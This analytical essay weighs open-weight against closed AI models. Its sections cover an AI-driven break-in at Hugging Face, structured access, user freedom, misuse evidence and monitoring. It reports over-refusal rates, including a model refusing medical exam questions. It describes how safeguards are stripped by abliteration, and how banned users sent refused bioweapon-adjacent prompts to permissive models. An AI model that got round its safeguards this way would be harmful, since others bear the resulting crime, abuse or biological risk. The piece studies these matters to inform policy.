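At first, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attack in fact came from closed models whose developer had reduced their refusals for a test. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, and an open-weight model helped with the investigation. The incident also shows how much damage capable models can do with weakened safeguards, even when nobody intends to attack the victim.

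### Whether access favours defenders

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, 25 companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions on open models. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the models and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that openness lets many teams find and repair vulnerabilities, as it has in open-source software.

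The comparison with software works well when a model helps find bugs in other programs. If an open model finds a vulnerability in a hospital's records system, the hospital wants to fix it. The comparison is weaker for flaws in the model's own safeguards. Someone who has removed a model's refusals won't install an update that restores them, and the danger is mostly to other people. Publicly disclosing such a flaw therefore mainly helps make the next model safer.

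Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agrees with the letter that they widen access, help competition and give customers more control. But he rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

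His main example is biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, and he points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Defenders would have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to millions of people, and having the same model as the attacker would speed up only part of that work.

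Software defenders can act much faster. Hugging Face closed the vulnerabilities and rebuilt the affected machines within days. So even if equal access favours defenders in cybersecurity, it may favour attackers in biology, and evidence from the Hugging Face case can't settle the biological question. Amodei's example doesn't settle it either. He gives no evidence that any current open-weight model has this ability, and presents the balance between attack and defence as something that rigorous testing before release should establish. (He wants such testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.)

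It is also uncertain whether equal access favours defenders in cybersecurity. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took led nowhere, but failures barely set them back, and enough attempts succeeded to get them in. Hugging Face wrote in its technical report, "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Defenders have advantages too, since they can inspect and scan their code before anyone attacks. But a model that finds a hundred vulnerabilities helps only if someone repairs them, and a small clinic may have no one to do that.

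Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, makes a narrower argument. He told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage "while capable models remain available for attackers". This is convincing for models that are already public, because defenders gain nothing by leaving them to attackers. It is partly circular as an argument for publishing the next, more capable model, since publication would help make that model available to attackers. A developer can answer that a competitor will soon publish an equivalent model, but then the argument depends on how soon that happens and how capable the competitor's model is.

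Both sides have commercial interests in the answer. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Hugging Face has built its business around open models. Some of the letter's signatories also compete with the few closed-model providers whose power it warns about. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers if cheaper open ones are good enough. Amodei acknowledges that barring American businesses from using open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that this has never been his goal and that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. Anthropic also had reason to defend its own safeguards, because they had blocked Hugging Face's investigation.

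Commercial interest doesn't reliably predict who signed. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, but The Indian Express lists both among the later signatories, leaving Anthropic as the only major developer of leading models that had not signed. A company can profit from closed models and still want the freedom to release the weights of others, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Whether structured access could replace public weights

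Structured access means giving chosen people controlled use of a model, or of its weights, instead of publishing it. A provider can let a researcher examine activations through an interface without handing over the weights, or give vetted testers a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI runs a Trusted Access for Cyber programme and admitted Hugging Face to it after the break-in. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told CNA that American developers should move in this direction and stop applying the same refusals to everyone.

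Whether such arrangements could replace public weights depends on the work.

| Work | What it requires | Could structured access provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Studying how a model represents refusal | Access to activations, and a way to change them | Yes, if the provider builds a suitable interface |
| Measuring what a model can do when it doesn't refuse | A helpful-only version | Yes, for testers the provider accepts |
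| Testing an open-weight model's tamper resistance | Freedom to alter the weights | Yes, before release, if the developer invites outside testers |
| Analysing malicious code | A capable model that accepts it | Yes, for teams that have approval before they need it |
| Analysing data that must stay in-house | Weights on the user's own machines | Only if the provider licenses the weights privately |
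| Repeating an old experiment | An unchanged copy of the model | Only while the provider keeps that version available |

On this evidence, structured access could cover much of the research and some of the defensive work. Hugging Face might not have needed GLM 5.2 if it had joined a suitable programme before July. But the programme would have had to approve Hugging Face in advance, and a hosted model would still have received the attacker's data and the stolen credentials. Hugging Face also didn't know when it began its analysis that OpenAI's models were behind the attack. If it had used an OpenAI service, it would have been sending evidence to the company whose models had broken in.

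Structured access also has technical drawbacks. One approach uses secure enclaves, protected computing environments where outsiders can work with a model but cannot copy it. Charnock and colleagues think such privacy-preserving tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves also still require all parties to be online at once. Vetting does not remove the risk of misuse either, since a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting that risk with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of each evaluator's activity. Nobody can impose such controls on people who download public weights.

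Critics of structured access object that it lets a company choose who examines its models. The company may prefer testers who are unlikely to embarrass it, and an unknown student or an outspoken critic may never get access. Public weights take that choice away from the company. They also let independent researchers repeat a published experiment on the same model, which makes it harder for the company to report only its best results.

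*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) often comes up in this debate because it argues that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. That argument supports deeper access, but not necessarily publishing the weights. The paper also discusses technical, legal and physical safeguards that would let auditors examine a model in depth while its weights stay private.

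In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues warned that outside researchers who test commercial models in good faith may fear losing their accounts or facing legal action, and that companies' own access programmes lack independence from corporate interests. They proposed that developers promise not to punish such research. That promise would protect researchers who test a hosted model through its ordinary interface, but it would not give them a helpful-only version or access to the activations. The outside researchers who studied R1 did not need an invitation or a promise from DeepSeek, because they could download the weights.

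## The argument from user freedom and the spread of power

Some defenders of open weights think people should be free to alter a model on their own computer, including by removing its refusals, simply because they want to. They think this requires no research purpose, just as repainting a car requires none. They argue that people should control their own tools and that a few companies shouldn't decide what people may ask. They also fear that only the powerful will have unrestricted models.

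### Control over one's own tools

The idea of user freedom is older than today's AI. In 1983 the American programmer Richard Stallman started the free-software movement, which holds that users should control the programs they run. The freedoms it claims for software, including the freedom to change a program and share the result, are much the same as those in the Open Source AI Definition. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appealed to this history when he shared the July 2026 open letter on open weights.

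Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes models without refusals, made the case for them in *Uncensored Models* (2023). "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote, comparing an open model with his toaster, car, lighter and knife. He wants his own model to answer his questions without arguing with him.

Hartford also objects that models refuse legitimate requests. Novelists write about murder and torture, some adults enjoy erotic role play, and wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one. Many open models of the time had picked up ChatGPT's values by training on its answers, and he thinks those values reflect American culture and a progressive bias. He wants Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have their own model. But he accepts that public chatbots should resist answering dangerous questions, and that people who use an uncensored model are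 responsible for what they do with its output.

The comparison with household tools supports Hartford's argument less than he suggests. Owning a car doesn't entitle anyone to drive it on the pavement, and many countries restrict carrying knives in public. People have the strongest claim to do as they like with their own things when only they bear the consequences. Using a modified model to write a violent novel leaves nobody else worse off, but using it to write a scam harms the victim, whoever owns the computer it runs on.

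Hartford later asked GPT-4 to criticise his essay and then to defend it, and published both answers in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He judged his own argument to be stronger and correct. The defence includes the standard reply to the problem of harm, which is to punish misuse rather than restrict the tool. Driving is dangerous too, but the law allows it and penalises those who break the rules.

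However, road safety depends on more than punishment. Drivers need licences, and number plates help the police trace a car. When a model runs offline, its developer gets no record of what anyone asked. A defender can answer that kitchen knives carry no registration number either, and that people don't need a licence to use them. Whether a model should be treated like a knife or a car depends on how much harm one person can do with it, and ownership doesn't settle that.

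### Who decides what a model refuses

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing safeguards, objects to the big companies behind closed models setting the limits. "There's this very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable," he told NPR in May 2026, in a report carried by WXXI News. He said that their control creates "a stifling intellectual climate".

There is good evidence that companies can change these limits without telling anyone. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. The researchers found no public announcement of either change. Texas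 legislators were passing a bill against mailing abortion pills at about that time, but the timing alone doesn't show that the bill influenced GPT-5's refusals.

Governments also put pressure on these decisions. Dai and colleagues note that Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and that in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that federal contracts would go only to language models that are "ideologically neutral".

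Models also tend to give moral reasons for refusing. In tests described in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70% of the reasons models gave for not complying were ethical. The models complied with only 21% of the requests, so many were evidently requests that developers want models to refuse. The results show that refusals often imply a judgement of the user, but not that the judgement is usually wrong.

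Weidmann's description is therefore largely accurate, but it doesn't justify removing refusals altogether, because a small group can make good decisions as well as bad ones. His complaint is strongest where a refusal seems to serve the company or a government more than it protects anyone.

### Retraining DeepSeek R1

For example, DeepSeek's original R1 model often refused to answer questions about topics that China censors, or repeated the government's position. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, attributes this to China's legal requirements for AI platforms.

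In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published a retrained version of R1. Its model card, *R1 1776*, gives the purpose as removing Chinese Communist Party censorship. Perplexity also wanted R1's reasoning ability for its own products and, according to eWeek, said it could not use the model without first dealing with the censorship.

Perplexity's experts identified about 300 topics censored in China, and the company trained R1 further on factual answers to questions about them. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a report by DeepLearning.AI, the original model censored about 85% of the sensitive questions in a test of 1,000 prompts, and the retrained model censored none. The two models' scores on four tests of language and mathematics differed by at most about one percentage point, with the largest difference on competition mathematics.

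Perplexity ran this evaluation itself, with an unspecified mix of human and AI judges. It also didn't disclose exactly where its replacement answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Users now had to trust Perplexity's choices about Chinese politics instead of DeepSeek's, although they could compare the two versions.

Microsoft then made its own version. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who worked on it, report that it answered 99.3% of about 3,300 prompts on blocked topics, against 99.1% for Perplexity's. Microsoft had also trained it on 110,000 examples meant to teach safe behaviour. On a separate test of 320 harmful requests, it produced harmful content less than half as often as the original R1 or Perplexity's version. *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft's model card, describes the model as still "restrictive" on truly harmful content.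 These are also a company's tests of its own product, but they suggest that a developer can remove political blocks and strengthen other refusals at the same time.

Microsoft started with a model that already refused some requests and selectively changed its refusals. This weakens Hartford's claim that anyone who wants to give a model different values must start with one that has none of the original refusals.

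The R1 case supports a freedom to alter models much better than it supports removing every refusal. But defenders of removability can reasonably reply that both kinds of change rely on the same access to the weights, so a developer that found a way to make refusals permanent could make political censorship permanent too. A government that now requires censorship might well require developers to make it permanent.

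### Safeguard or censorship?

Most people outside China would call R1's political refusals censorship, but would call a refusal to help build a bomb a safeguard. Chinese regulators could describe both kinds of refusal as protecting the public. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), China's rules require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A content-neutral rule would have to distinguish censorship from safeguards without first deciding which subjects or opinions are acceptable.

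One possible test for telling safeguards from censorship is harm to third parties. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that preventing harm to others is the only thing that justifies forcing people to act against their will. By this test, a model's refusal would be a safeguard if answering would put other people at risk, and censorship if it wouldn't.

Another question is whether the people affected would endorse the refusal. People who live near a would-be bomber would presumably want a model to refuse him, but people who want to read about their own country's history would not want it to refuse them.

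| Request | Would an answer endanger third parties? | Would those affected endorse a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a bomb | Yes | Almost all potential victims would |
| A history of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings | No | Some officials would, but bereaved families and most readers would not |
| A violent novel about invented people | No | Most writers and readers would not |
| Information about abortion pills | People disagree about whether a foetus is a third party | They disagree for the same reason |
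| Suicide methods, for someone in crisis | Usually not directly | The person might, after recovering |

An experiment by Liu and colleagues helps to show whether refusals depend on harm. They asked ten models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities, changing only the names of the cities and the government. When asked in English, the four leading Chinese models they tested refused 86.1% of requests set in China and 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign country. In one case, Moonshot AI's Kimi helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for Chinese cities.

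If these refusals were about harm to other people, changing "Washington" to "Beijing" should make little difference. Organising a petition may be more dangerous in Beijing, but the danger is to the organiser, who has chosen to take the risk. American models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign country. The experiment can't show why the models differ or whether regulation is the cause. The gap was much smaller when the researchers gave the Chinese models the requests in Chinese, partly because the models then often avoided helping without openly refusing.

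The harm test works well here only if people agree on what harm is. A government that counts damage to "social stability" as harm can pass almost any censorship off as a safeguard. Companies can define harm broadly too. The test Microsoft used to measure harmful content covers copyright violations as well as chemical and biological threats. Restricting harm to injury, serious loss and violations of people's rights would rule out the worst abuses. Somebody would still have to decide how likely the harm must be, since even a chemistry lesson could help someone poison people.

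The endorsement test works better for suicide, because a person in crisis may later be glad that a model refused. It works less well when a majority endorses a restriction that mainly affects someone else. For example, most people in a conservative country might endorse keeping information about homosexuality from a gay teenager. Censorship also makes the test hard to apply, since people can't easily judge the value of information they have never been allowed to see.

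Neither test is fully content-neutral, because both require a view about whose interests count. Laws against threats, fraud and libel require one too, and that doesn't make them all censorship. The two tests give the same answers on the bomb and on Tiananmen Square, which is enough to reject the claim that every refusal merely reflects someone's politics. They can't give an answer on abortion pills that both sides would accept, so the objection to letting a few companies decide is harder to dismiss in that case.

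### How often models refuse harmless requests

Users also complain about refusals that serve no purpose, but these seem fairly rare in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 English prompts sampled from real chatbot conversations, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refusing the most. Refusals of harmless prompts were probably rarer still, because some of the prompts may have been harmful even though the source data had been filtered to remove toxic ones. In 2025, Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia text and found similar refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9%.

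Developers report even lower figures for some closed models. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* cites Anthropic's own finding that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures depend heavily on which requests a company chooses to test. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of biology prompts, says that developers' claims about refusals in scientific work rest on "no shared evidence base".

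Scientists and doctors can run into refusals much more often than the average user. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused medical exam-style questions about anatomy and pharmacology, as well as routine cases of rare metabolic disease. Its refusal rate was well above the rate of under 5% of sessions that Anthropic reports for its biology and chemistry classifier. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a set of medical questions contains far more biology than an average conversation, but the classifier isn't supposed to catch exam questions on anatomy.

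More refusals don't necessarily make a model safer. RefusalBench scores how well models distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than treating them all alike. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of prompts and Amazon's Nova Pro refused almost none, but both scored 0.09. However, *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. It concludes that developers can increase refusals on dangerous topics without increasing them across biology.

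These numbers matter little to someone who believes in a right to alter one's own tools, because that right would hold even if models never refused a harmless request. They matter more to someone who wants a model that works. The medical study could not establish whether a hosted filter caused Fable 5's refusals. If one did, a downloaded model would avoid the problem without anyone removing its refusals. If the weights caused them, narrower retraining may fix the problem, as it did with R1.

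### Altering a copy and publishing it

Hartford publishes his altered models, and Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available even if hosts take modified models down. A right to modify models doesn't cover distributing altered models or tools to others. Many countries let people brew beer at home but require a licence to sell it, because selling it affects more people than the brewer.

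Defenders answer that few people can retrain a model as large as R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Perplexity's correction was useful to others because Perplexity published it, and the model's Hugging Face page at one point showed 57,030 downloads in a month. If nobody could publish an altered model, only companies and experts would benefit from the freedom to alter one. The free-software movement claims a right to share changed programs for much the same reason.

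This is a convincing case for letting people share altered models in general, but not for letting them share every altered model, just as freedom of the press doesn't protect every publication. A rule could allow a version of R1 that discusses Chinese history and forbid one that also gives instructions for weapons. But somebody would have to apply that rule, and they would then face Weidmann's objection.

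### Whether removing refusals spreads power

Weidmann also worries about what happens if only the powerful have unrestricted models. He told NPR that this "will lock in power structure forever". In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, had similarly argued that strict licensing and surveillance of models could concentrate power and undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. He called the balance between defending society and empowering it to defend itself "delicate".

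Some of this inequality already exists, since Anthropic's Mythos models have fewer safeguards than the Fable versions meant for general use. A government with access to a less restricted model could use it to plan a propaganda campaign while its critics' chatbots refused to discuss politics.

Removing refusals would narrow only part of the gap between private citizens and large companies or states, because it doesn't make a model more capable. WXXI News reports that open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by less than a year, but even that lag can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. Large companies and states also have more computers, data and staff, so they can do more than a private citizen even with the same model.

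Not all advocates of wider access are outsiders. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a prominent American venture capital firm, was funding work on uncensored models. The firm also signed the July letter. Open models can enrich powerful investors as well as help people who distrust them, though the firm's involvement doesn't refute Weidmann's argument.

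A more serious difficulty is that some of this power is power over other people. A man who has no influence over his government may still have power over his wife, and a modified model could help him monitor or threaten her. Small governments and armed groups can download models too. A state that can train its own model doesn't need to remove the safeguards from someone else's, but a police force that can't train one might find a modified model very useful.

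Howard and Weidmann could answer that abuse by many small actors is easier to resist than abuse by a single actor that nobody can challenge. That is plausible for propaganda, where rivals can reply to each other, but less so for violence, where access to the same model as the attacker does not protect a victim.

Some of Liu and colleagues' test requests came from imagined citizens who wanted help with lawful petitions and criticism of their governments. Others asked for help rigging elections, suppressing the opposition and persecuting ethnic groups. Retraining like Microsoft's might get a model to answer the first group of requests and still refuse the second. Removing all of a model's refusals would make it more likely to help with both.

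## The argument from misuse, and the evidence for it

Critics of open weights argue that some people will use modified models to commit crimes that intact safeguards would have prevented. For such a crime to happen, someone must want to do harm, a modified model must give them a correct and useful answer, and they must act on it without anyone noticing in time to stop them.

If any link fails, that request leads to no harm. A would-be poisoner may get a wrong answer, lack the skill to use a right one, or place an order that leads the supplier to call the police. There is good evidence that modified models answer harmful requests, and some evidence that criminals look for such models. Evidence that the answers help people do serious harm is much weaker. For some harms, though, the chain is shorter. A fake nude picture of a real person doesn't have to be correct, and making one takes no laboratory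 skill.

### Crime

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for criminal uses of what it calls uncensored models. The researchers collected 17,104 text-generating models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". Many of the models had incomplete descriptions, so the researchers also traced the models and datasets each one was built from. A model trained on a collection of toxic answers, for instance, is probably uncensored even if its page doesn't mention it. A program trained on 2,436 labelled examples then classified 11,598 of the models as uncensored.

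To check the results, the researchers gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 uncensored models and 22 models with safeguards. On average, the uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts and the models with safeguards answered 23%. The researchers also compared a sample of abliterated models with their originals, which better isolates the effect of removing safeguards. The originals answered 12.5% of the prompts and the abliterated versions answered 68.0%.

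The label "uncensored" covers base models as well as modified ones. Base models have been through pretraining but not refusal training, so they had no safeguards to remove. The most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is a base model from the French company Mistral. The list also includes R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to answer questions about Chinese politics. About three-quarters of the entries are compressed copies of other models. The total of 11,598 is therefore a poor measure of how many models people have built for crime.

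The researchers then searched for applications that used these models.

| Where they looked | What they found | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications advertised as uncensored | 52 that ran on uncensored models | Sexual role play (37), general chat (15), hacking and malicious code (10), sexual stories (8); some served several purposes |
| Public projects on GitHub | 229 that used uncensored models | Mostly harmless purposes; the researchers judged 14 malicious, all for sexual role play or stories |
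| Three underground forums | 32 listings about uncensored models | Promoting applications, or explaining how to build one |

Most of what Lin and colleagues class as malicious is sexual. They count erotic role play as a cybercrime, although fiction about invented adults is legal in many countries. But some of the material is much worse, and one role-play service with over 14,000 active users reportedly offered scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The service banned such scenarios and began removing them, but some users got around the rules.

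The ten hacking applications are also hard to judge from the outside. One is advertised as a "cybersecurity co-pilot", which security teams have good reasons to want, but the examples on its home page included requests for help with attacks.

The forum listings are better evidence of criminal intent. Of the 32 listings, 20 promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users taught others how to build their own. Some sellers claimed that their service ran on an early base model, so nobody had needed to remove safeguards from it. A listing shows that a seller expects criminals to want the product, but it doesn't show that the product works or that anyone used it on a victim. Sellers on criminal forums also have good reason to exaggerate.

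### Sexual images

In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates AI systems, published tests of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven produced fake nude images, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. The testers did not have to get around any protection. The entry also mentions sexualised images of children.

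Press coverage made the finding sound broader than it was. According to the summary line of Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026), researchers found that "the majority of its models" would make such images, but most models on Hugging Face don't edit images.

AI Forensics found that the seven tools lacked safeguards, not that anyone had removed them. A rule against removing safeguards would have made no difference, because the tools complied with requests as published. Their publishers could have added protections, and Hugging Face could have taken the tools down. The OECD entry attributes the problem to the platform's lack of moderation. Still, the finding supports part of the case against open weights, since a provider running the same tool as a service could have filtered the requests.

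This misuse takes the fewest steps to cause harm, because making the image already violates the person it depicts. Sharing it may do lasting damage. The tests show what the tools will do, but they don't measure how many people use them that way. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and making intimate images of others without consent, but note that there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are.

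### Violence

The public evidence on violence is mostly anecdotal, as NPR acknowledged in its report on WXXI News. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, described a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack on Trump Tower. The person may have been boasting. Even if the claim was true, it doesn't show that the model gave a correct answer or that the person meant to carry out an attack.

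In NPR's other examples, someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's refusals, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. Several people on X wrote that they had used modified models to make pornography, which may have been legal. These cases show that people want such models, sometimes for bad reasons.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, worries more about modified models encouraging violence than about the information they provide. He has seen them respond cheerfully to the idea of building a bomb, and fears that this could lead an isolated person further towards violence. NPR gives no example of a modified model having this effect, but it reports that some parents accuse ordinary chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves, so the problem may not depend on removing safeguards.

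### Whether modified models will answer

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for their developers, published tests of modified models. The Irish Times, which carried the article, reports that versions of Google's and Meta's open models responded to prompts about weapons, malware and child abuse. The newspaper's journalists had removed the safeguards from Meta's model in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

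These tests confirm that modified models will answer, and suggest that more people can now obtain one. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing safeguards might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor" but is now much easier for the average person.

But the article doesn't establish whether the answers were correct, and how much that matters depends on the request. A story that sexualises children is harmful however badly it is written. A criminal can find out whether malicious code works by running it. But a beginner may have no way to tell that an answer about a poison is wrong. Lin and colleagues' tests have a similar limit. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer and had two other AI models rate how harmful it was, but a harmful-sounding answer can contain instructions that don't work.

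A large increase in answers to harmful requests may cause little or no increase in harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a poisoning, and models answer at the rates that Lin and colleagues measured before and after abliteration. The original models would answer 125 people and the modified ones 680. If one answer in twenty were good enough to use, about 6 people would get a usable answer from the original models and 34 from the modified ones. If the models lacked the information to give anyone a usable answer, removing their refusals would make no difference.

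The companies' replies to the Financial Times rely partly on this point. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses what its open models can do and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. But a model could help with a great deal of fraud without posing a catastrophic risk.

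### Whether the answers help

To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have a model with similar people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made this comparison in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus widely used in gene therapy.

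The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They got safety training and a short course in using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use.

The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

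AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it. They added this analysis because few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned in advance.

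The main result does not rule out uplift from AI. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted much higher success rates, so the work was harder for beginners than they had expected.

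The participants' records suggest that AI didn't help more because people lacked both correct answers and practical skill. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

The trial's participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, rather than modified models. Those classifiers can't explain the weak results, but the models still had their trained refusals and may have declined some requests. The tasks were ordinary laboratory work, so refusals were probably less of an obstacle than they would be for someone who asked openly about a weapon.

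Results from mid-2025 models also don't show what later models can do. A model that gets DNA sequences right would remove one of the main obstacles the participants faced, and people are becoming more practised at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

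Anthropic has since written in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can't offer the same assurance about its current models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so those available by mid-2026 were probably about as capable as the models in the trial. The trial is therefore better evidence about recent open-weight models than about future ones.

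In one respect the trial may overstate the danger. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion. (The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. It had a seat on the advisory board but, according to the paper, no authority over the design.)

### Recall, repair and monitoring

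This uncertainty matters more because developers can't correct a mistaken release when better evidence appears. Once they publish a model's weights, they can't recall them, repair the copies already in use or see what people do with them.

Hosting platforms can't fully make up for developers' inability to recall released models. Lin and colleagues found that other platforms had copied 3,826 of the uncensored models in their study, about a third, from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face deleted one of these models, people could still download it elsewhere.

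Monitoring gives a provider a chance to notice misuse before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how its investigators detect suspicious activity, examine it, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learned to strengthen the safeguards. All the later steps depend on detection. In the year to March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. No developer can produce a comparable figure for an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

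Crimes can still be detected without a provider's monitoring. Fraud victims go to the police, banks notice unusual payments, and investigators can search a suspect's computer. But detection usually comes after the crime, which is too late to prevent an attack that kills many people.

The lack of monitoring also distorts the evidence. The most detailed accounts of AI misuse concern closed models, because their providers can look for it. The scarcity of similar accounts for modified open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that their misuse is rare, but critics of open weights can't treat it as evidence that misuse is common.

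Developers can't withdraw weights once they have published them, so they have a reason to be cautious even if they think serious harm is unlikely. If they wait a year, they can still publish then, and they can reconsider if a trial in the meantime finds a large uplift. But waiting keeps the model from researchers and small firms, and it protects nobody if people can already download something equally capable.

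### What account bans achieve

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse shows what a provider can do when it keeps the weights private. It describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Much of the research could also have led to vaccines or treatments.

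CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but in the original, that remark is about the company's evaluations of its models. The cases are evidence that scientists want to use Claude for research with dangerous applications, not that Claude can help build a weapon.

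In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and a military institute was to carry out the work. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and informed government authorities and other AI companies.

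The platform's operator returned within days and then changed the platform so that more permissive models received the biology prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these models were open-weight. The bans therefore caused some disruption but did not stop the research. Because of monitoring, Anthropic and the authorities still learned that the research existed, and the company could follow some of its later progress. If the scientists had used only a downloaded model, no provider would have seen any of their work.

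Another researcher used Claude for weeks to plan work on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such requests on its stronger models, so the researcher used only the weakest ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical. The safeguards limited the capabilities available to this researcher, whereas someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can use everything the model can do.

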